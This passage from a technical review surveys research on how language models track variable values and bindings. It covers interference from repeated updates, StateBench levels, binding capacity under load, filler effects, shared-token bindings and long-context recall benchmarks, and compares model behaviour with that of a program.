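Longer lists of updates also make the text longer, so the researchers kept the text the same and varied how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when asked about two categories but less than 5 per cent accurate when asked about 46, so length alone does not explain the drop. Some of the drop may come from having to produce 46 answers at once, which is a different problem from choosing between old and new values.

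Instructions to forget the earlier values of a category had little effect, raising accuracy by less than 10 percentage points at 100 updates. They also made errors cluster around the values just before the instruction. Inserting a pretend exchange helped more. In it, a user asked for the current values, an assistant answered, and the user announced a new list. With this exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it normally did at 30 to 45, though accuracy still fell as the number of updates grew.

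In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) ran a similar test on 39 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus, and asked for either the first or the last value. Average accuracy for the last value fell from 94 per cent with three values per category to 3 per cent with 300, while accuracy for the first value was still 25 per cent with 300. Across all list lengths, all 39 models did better on the first value than on the last. The gap was small for Claude 4.5 Opus, which scored 178 out of 188 for first values and 170 for last values.

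This is a clear failure of the fourth test. In a program, the second assignment overwrites the first value, but in these models the first value was often easier to retrieve than the current one. Among wrong answers to questions about the last value, 56 per cent were earlier values of the right category and only 0.2 per cent were values that did not appear in the text. Most of the remaining wrong answers gave no value. Keeping old values can be useful. A person may well ask what a patient's first blood pressure reading was, and a program would need a separate list of readings to answer that.

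### Copies, increments and swaps

The interference tests use only fixed values, so a model can ignore every assignment except the last. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, a four-level benchmark that also tests updates that depend on earlier ones.

| Level | Example | What the reader must follow |
|---|---|---|
| Immutable assignment | `let x = 4` | The only value |
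| Assignment by value | `x = 4`, then `x = 2` | The last assignment |
| Self-reference | `x = x + 5` | The running total |
| Assignment by reference | `x = y`, or a swap of `x` and `y` | Every link between variables |

The researchers start with a sequence of swaps and fixed assignments, then change the updates to make matching sequences for the other levels. At the easiest level, each assignment repeats the variable's initial value, so it doesn't matter whether the model reads the first assignment or the last. The second level corresponds to the fourth test.

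Every sequence appears in six formats: integer code, spreadsheet cells, painted cubes, people moving between rooms, coloured status lights, and "magic numbers" scattered through an essay. The same step might tell the model to copy the contents of cell C1 into cell A1, or to paint cube 1 the same colour as cube 3. Smaller models did much better with magic numbers than with spreadsheet cells. At the easiest level, some were near-perfect with magic numbers but near chance with spreadsheet cells, whereas a compiled program would run the same way whatever its variables stood for.

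Two pretrained models with 7 billion parameters got about 90 per cent right when assignments were by value, though their accuracy fell on longer texts. They did no better than chance on swaps at any length. The researchers also tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released in September 2026. These models did well on immutable assignments and assignments by value, but their accuracy on increments and swaps fell to chance once the text reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

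The newest models therefore do much better on the fourth test than the average in the interference experiments, though StateBench has at most 16 variables instead of 46. They have difficulty when values pass from one variable to another. If a program assigns only fixed values, a model can find the last assignment to `x` and ignore everything before it, but with swaps it can't skip the earlier steps, because an early change may end up in any variable. The researchers measured the share of steps at which changing a variable could alter the final result, and the median was 8 per cent for assignments by value and 75 per cent for swaps.

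Transformers may also face a theoretical limit here. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the hardest level in a single pass for texts of every length. Some other designs do not have this limit. One of them, Gated DeltaNet, keeps a memory $S$ that it changes at each token. In a simplified form, storing value $v$ under key $k$ gives

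$$S_{\text{new}} = (I - kk^\top)\,S + k v^\top.$$

The first term erases whatever $S$ held under $k$, and the second writes the new value. If the key for `x` is (1, 0) and the key for `y` is (0, 1), the memory is (5, 2) after the first two lines of the program above. Line 3 erases the 5, leaving (0, 2), then adds 9 to give (9, 2). This erasure is the removal step that Smolensky's scheme needed for rebinding. Among small networks trained on up to 256 assignments by value, Gated DeltaNet remained perfectly accurate on up to 64,000, while the best transformers began to fail at about ten times the training length.

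### Answering at once and answering after written reasoning

In the experiments on mechanisms, models had to answer immediately. A model that first reasons in writing can note that "`x` is now 9" and answer from its latest note. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, provide some evidence on why such notes might help. They trained Qwen3-0.6B on Python sessions that rearranged five variables and sometimes printed part of the result. The model could follow simple swaps when the printed lines came often, but its accuracy dropped quickly as they became rarer. However, the printed values were always correct, while a model's own notes may contain mistakes.

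*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* suggests a related reason. When an operation comes late in a long sequence, its effect on a box is harder to decode with a probe at that box's label. Writing out the steps would divide the long sequence into short ones, where the effect is easier to decode.

Written reasoning has helped some models much more than others. Wang and Sun compared four reasoning models with their ordinary versions, and only one did better. Other models could state that the answer was at the end of the list but still failed to retrieve it. In Chattaraj and Raj's tests of 39 models, the reasoning model o1 ranked first at retrieving first values and 35th at retrieving last values. Guo and colleagues found that brief reasoning improved Qwen's accuracy, but allowing it a longer direct answer did not. With 256 old values, GPT-4o answered 32 of 36 questions with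 an old value even after brief reasoning, while GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly.

The timing of the reasoning may partly explain this. A model starts writing only after it has read all the updates, so its first note about `x` depends on the same attention that might select an old value. To avoid this, it would have to go through the updates again in order and write down each change.

Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 logs of 2,048 operations that moved items among 16 slots, and asked what one slot held at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 9 of 40 cases and Opus 4.8 in 18. Nine of the Opus responses reached the output length limit. Both models answered all 40 questions correctly when given the final state. A model could track the state by writing out all 16 slots after every operation, but that would take 32,768 entries. It could write only the changes, but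 it would then have to find the latest note for each slot among many outdated ones.

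## Accuracy tests under load: how many bindings models can hold

Even when each name in a text receives only one value, so there are no old values to confuse with the current one, a model can answer wrongly. The text may contain too many name-value pairs, too much other text may come between the pairs and the question, or the grammar may force two bindings onto one token. Real documents often combine these problems, so researchers have to vary them separately to find which one causes an error.

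### Recall as the number of pairs grows

*In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) measures how many name-value pairs small open-weight models can recall. The preprint, from the company Efficient Computation, is still under review. Each text lists $K$ pairs, sometimes followed by a block of unrelated tokens, and ends with a prompt for the value paired with one of the names. An invented example with two pairs is "Alice: paint. Bob: cook. The task for Bob is:". The values come from a pool of 25 words, and an answer is correct if the model scores the right word above the other 24. Random guessing would give 4 per cent accuracy.

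The researchers summarise each model's capacity in two ways. Both look for the load at which recall has fallen halfway from the model's score on a single pair to 4 per cent. The simpler measure, $k^*$, is the smallest tested load at which recall is below this midpoint. The other, $K_{50}$, comes from fitting a smooth curve to recall at all the tested loads:

$$r(K) = \frac{1}{1 + (K/K_{50})^{\beta}}, \qquad \text{recall} = b + (C - b)\,r(K).$$

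$C$ is recall with one pair, and $b$ is the 4 per cent recall expected from random choice. $r(K)$ is the share of above-chance performance that remains at load $K$, and $\beta$ sets how steeply that share falls as $K$ grows. The table shows the results for an invented model with $C = 0.96$, $K_{50} = 8$ and $\beta = 1.5$.

| Pairs | Recall | Recall from guessing among the listed values |
|---|---|---|
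| 1 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 16 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 24 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

(The fitted curve passes slightly below the measured score for one pair, which is why the first row gives 0.92 instead of 0.96.)

Recall falls gradually here, but a threshold can make the decline look sudden. Recall drops only from 50 to 46 per cent between eight and nine pairs, but someone who reported only whether the model was above the midpoint would say that it could hold eight pairs and failed at nine. The value of $k^*$ also depends on which loads the researchers test. It would be 9 if they tested every load, but 16 if they went straight from 8 to 16. A second model that scored 49 per cent at eight pairs would have a $k^*$ of 8, although the two models hardly differ. Ravulapalli and Chadha therefore treat $k^*$ as a rough summary, not evidence of a sharp limit.

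Another problem with low values of $k^*$ is that guessing can produce them, as the last column shows. A model that retained the values in the list, but not which name each belonged to, could guess among them and score 50 per cent with two pairs and 33 per cent with three, giving it a $k^*$ of 2 or 3. A $k^*$ of 3 is therefore very weak evidence of binding. Recall at higher loads is more informative. Four models with a $k^*$ below 8 were still right 27 to 38 per cent of the time with eight pairs and no filler, at least twice the rate expected from guessing, so they had retained some of the pairings.

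The midpoint is also a poor guide to reliable recall. The model in the table keeps 90 per cent of its above-chance performance only up to about 1.8 pairs. A model with a higher midpoint can even drop to the 90 per cent level at fewer pairs. For example, a model with $K_{50} = 20$ and $\beta = 0.9$ drops to that level at about 1.7 pairs, while one with $K_{50} = 8$ and $\beta = 1.8$ does so at about 2.4. Ravulapalli and Chadha did not observe such a reversal, but the steepness $\beta$ ranged from 0.5 to 1.8 across their models, and models with a higher $K_{50}$ tended to have shallower curves.

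### Model size and training

Among models with up to 3 billion parameters, larger ones held more pairs. Ravulapalli and Chadha fitted the relation

$$K_{50} = c\,N^{0.82},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $c$ is a constant. A model with twice as many parameters would have a $K_{50}$ about 1.8 times as high, and one with ten times as many would have a $K_{50}$ about 6.6 times as high. The fit uses 11 models from four families and accounts for 73 per cent of the variation ($R^2 = 0.73$). With so few families, the exponent could plausibly be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.25, so a tenfold increase in size might multiply capacity by anything from 5 to 18. The researchers also found the relation after looking at the data, and nobody has yet repeated it as a planned test.

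A broader comparison, which used $k^*$ and included models with up to 12 billion parameters, found a less regular pattern. In the Pythia family, $k^*$ rose from 3 at 410 million parameters to 4 at 1.4 billion and 6 at 2.8 billion, then fell to 4 at both 6.9 billion and 12 billion. In the newer Qwen2.5 family, it rose from 3 at 0.5 billion parameters to 10 at 1.5 billion and 24 at 3 billion, then fell to 16 at 7 billion. The Pythia figures do not directly contradict the fitted relation, because they rise up to 2.8 billion parameters and the fit leaves out the two larger models. But they show that one can't simply extend the relation to larger models.

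Training may explain some of the difference between the families. The median $k^*$ was 3 for the 17 models with training recipes from before 2023 and 16 for the 12 newer ones. A recipe includes the data, optimiser, architecture and anything else that changed between the two periods, so the comparison can't identify which part mattered. The groups also overlap. The older OPT-6.7B reached 24, while the newer OLMoE reached only 6. Further training to follow instructions did not change the $k^*$ of OLMo-2-7B, which was 16 before that training and after every stage.

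In the smaller sample of models with up to 3 billion parameters, the effect of the recipe disappeared once Ravulapalli and Chadha took size into account. Only three of the 11 models in that sample were new, so this is weak evidence that recipes don't matter. They might instead matter mainly in larger models.

The absolute numbers are even less reliable than the comparisons. The first set of tests had only enough names for 24 pairs, so the true value for a model with a $k^*$ of 24 may be much higher. The two sets of tests also gave different results for some models. OPT-1.3B had a $k^*$ of 10 in the first and a $K_{50}$ of 38 in the second, although both measures are meant to locate the same midpoint. The GPT-2 models had a $k^*$ of 3 in the first set, but they were left out of the second because they could not recall even a single pair well enough.

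A transformer with only 5 million parameters learned to hold about 3.7 pairs when it was trained from scratch on these lists. The fitted relation would predict 0.14 pairs for a network of that size, which isn't a meaningful number of pairs, so the comparison mainly shows that the relation fails for very small networks. Among the training runs that succeeded, doubling the number of pairs multiplied the median number of training steps by four to six.

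Finite memory also limits how many variables a program can store. But the program stores each one exactly until memory runs out, and then it normally stops with an error. With 16 pairs, the model in the table returns the wrong value 72 per cent of the time, with no error to show which answers are wrong.

### Where the errors occur in a list

One possible cause of a high error rate at 16 pairs is the interference between overlapping vectors that Smolensky described. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested one version of this idea in seven models. They tried to predict which questions a model would get wrong, using either the pair's position in the list or the overlap between the vectors for the names.

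Position predicted errors better than the overlap between the names' vectors did. When a wrong answer was compared with a right one, position correctly indicated which was wrong between 59 and 84 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Adding overlap improved this by less than half a percentage point. However, the vectors came from the names in the list, so the result doesn't rule out crowding among binding IDs.

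Ravulapalli and Chadha found that models did best on pairs near the start of the list and that accuracy did not recover at the end. Gur-Arieh and colleagues, by contrast, found that position signals were diffuse in the middle of a list but sharp at both ends. Ravulapalli and Chadha put 256 tokens of filler between the list and the question, which may have contributed to the difference because even the last pair was some distance from the question.

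Recall accuracy alone also can't show whether a model has lost a value or failed to find it. Suppose a model answers correctly 60 per cent of the time, apart from lucky guesses. It might keep 60 per cent of the values and always find the ones it keeps, or keep all of them and find 60 per cent. Both would produce the same accuracy curve. In a program, the first fault would be memory losing its contents, and the second would be reading from the wrong address.

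### Filler before the question

Adding pairs also lengthens the text, so the tests described so far do not fully separate the effects of the two. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded short lists to the length of long ones, the number of groups mattered more than the length. Ravulapalli and Chadha instead kept the number of pairs fixed and lengthened the text with filler.

With only one pair, 256 tokens of filler reduced recall by about 14 per cent in the median model. The loss was under 2 per cent in Qwen2.5-1.5B and over 50 per cent in Pythia-410M. These errors can't come from confusion between pairs, because there was no other pair.

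With eight pairs and no filler, recall ranged from 27 to 96 per cent across eight models, with a median of 54. After 256 tokens of filler, it ranged from 10 to 31 per cent, with a median of 20. Guessing among the eight listed values would give 12.5 per cent, so some models had lost nearly all the pairings. The models that did best without filler were not consistently the most resistant to it.

Filler cuts capacity by about half if the midpoint stays where it was without filler, but capacity hardly changes if the midpoint is recalculated from the model's lower score on a single pair with filler. This suggests that filler mainly makes every pair harder to retrieve and does little to increase confusion between pairs.

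The results with eight pairs fit this explanation less well. If filler only lowered the score on a single pair by 14 per cent, without changing the shape of the curve, the median at eight pairs should have fallen from 54 to about 47 per cent, but it fell to 20. The two results come from partly different sets of models, so they may not conflict, but filler could well increase confusion in some models.

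Filler would correspond to comments between lines 2 and 3 of the reference program. A compiler discards comments, which a transformer can't do with filler tokens.

### Two bindings on one token

A model can fail on a very short text if its sentences are awkwardly structured. Bogdan and Lindsey tested this with texts such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." The word "food" is the object of both verbs in its sentence, so the model has to link it to Alice as preparer and to Bob as consumer. It can't store either link at "Alice" or "Bob", because "food" comes later.

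The researchers wrote 100 texts of this kind and asked four questions about each, making 400 prompts. They supplied the start of the answer, such as "Bob is the one who prepares", and the model had to give the next word. They scored only the prompts where that word was one of the two objects, which was at least 79 per cent of prompts for every model.

Random choice would score 50 per cent, but a model can reach 75 per cent with only one binding per token. Suppose it stores only "Alice prepares" at "food" and only "Bob prepares" at "drinks". It earns 50 per cent by answering both questions about preparing correctly, and another 25 by guessing on both questions about consuming and getting half of them right. Only a score well above 75 per cent therefore suggests that the model holds two bindings on one token.

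Two control conditions stated the same facts in other ways:

- In the separated condition, each fact had its own sentence, as in "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food." Most models were nearly perfect.
- In the flipped condition, the object came first, as in "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob." Each person's token could then carry its own link to the food. Models did much better than on the original sentences.

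The original sentences are probably difficult because they require the model to store two links at one place and retrieve either of them later. This fits the finding that the prior-entity slot, which holds the previous character's trait, did not help models answer questions about that character. The number of bindings can't explain the difficulty, since the controls contain the same four bindings, and the texts are too short for distance to matter much.

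Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance on the original sentences. Larger open-weight models, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B, also made frequent errors. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly succeeded and did better than earlier or smaller models from the same companies, so the weakness was common but not a limit on transformers in general. Anthropic and Google have since released newer models.

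Researchers outside the companies can't examine the successful models' activations, so it is unknown how these models do it. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that the models could store each combination of person and verb as a single vector, keep each pair in its own slot, or avoid the problem by storing one link at "food" and the other at the full stop after it. A model that reasons in writing could also rewrite the text as four simple sentences before answering, but the test prevented this by requiring an immediate answer.

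A program has no trouble with a value that two variables share:

```
prepares = {Alice: food,   Bob: drinks}
consumes = {Alice: drinks, Bob: food}
```

The word `food` appears twice, but each entry has its own place in memory, and reading one does not affect the other. If a programmer wrote the assignments in a form the language did not allow, the program would report a syntax error rather than store one and guess the other.

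### Current models on long lists

The failures with 10 or 20 pairs come from small models, most of them several years old. More recently, *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for long texts, tested 30 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and gave the leading models texts of 512,000 tokens. For comparison with its own tasks, it included existing recall tests, in one of which the model must give the value of one key from a long list of keys and values. The leading models scored close to the maximum on these recall tests.

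The table gives the average recall score of several open-weight models, in per cent, on texts of increasing length.

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, instruction-tuned | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Kimi Linear, instruction-tuned | 99.2 | 98.9 | 98.9 | 98.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 99.9 | 99.1 | 97.9 | 37.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 96.7 | 75.1 | 59.6 | 0.0 |

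Filler and long lists evidently hurt the best recent models much less than the small models that Ravulapalli and Chadha tested. Qwen3 8B's score of zero probably has a different cause from its gradual decline. Yen and colleagues note that at 128,000 tokens, the text and the answer together can exceed a model's context window (the maximum length it can process), and that scores then fall to nearly zero. Exceeding the context window is the closest equivalent to a program running out of memory.

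A large context window does not guarantee good recall within it. In Chattaraj and Raj's tests of repeated updates, context window length had no effect on how well models retrieved the first or last value. The number of parameters predicted how well they retrieved first values, but not last ones.

Yen and colleagues also tested whether models can track many values that keep changing. One task describes 100 tables, each with five cups and three balls, and a long series of swaps between cups. The model must say where the three balls on one table end up. Another task has 500 piles of coins, to which people add coins, remove them, or swap whole piles. The leading models often did no better than simple guesses, such as a random cup for each ball or the starting number of coins for each pile, and some did worse. Yen and colleagues ran the models at a medium reasoning setting and told them not to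 solve the problems by writing code.

The question concerns only one table, so a model could go back through the text and follow just the swaps at that table, about one in a hundred. The results therefore don't show that these models can't hold 300 balls or 500 piles at once. Many models tried to work through the operations in writing but ran out of room. Raising the limit on written reasoning from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens did not generally help the open-weight models.

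The updates themselves seem to cause much of the difficulty. When Yen and colleagues raised the share of swaps in the coin task from 10 to 90 per cent, some of the open models' scores on shorter texts fell by as much as half, although the number of piles stayed the same. In the rebinding experiments, leading models also failed on long sequences of updates to only 16 variables. Measuring the effect of load would require varying the number of tables while keeping the number of swaps at the queried table constant, which Yen and colleagues have not yet done.

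### Exact retrieval with many variables

The small models clearly fail the fifth test, since their recall falls with every few pairs added and depends on a pair's position in the list. The best current models come close to passing when each name has one fixed value and each fact is on its own line.

Short tests can't easily distinguish a model that is almost always right from one that is always right. Yen and colleagues used 50 questions per dataset for the leading models because of the cost. A model with an error rate of nearly 6 per cent would still have about a one in twenty chance of getting all 50 right.

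Small error rates also matter more when a task depends on many values. Suppose that Gemma 4's average score of 99.1 per cent were its chance of retrieving any one value correctly, and that a task needed 100 values. If the errors were independent, the model would get all 100 right only about 40 per cent of the time. Ravulapalli and Chadha show how much this figure depends on whether errors occur together. It could be as high as 99.1 per cent if all the errors fell in the same attempts, or as low as 10 per cent if no two ever did. A program that reads 100 variables gets all of them right every time, barring a hardware fault.
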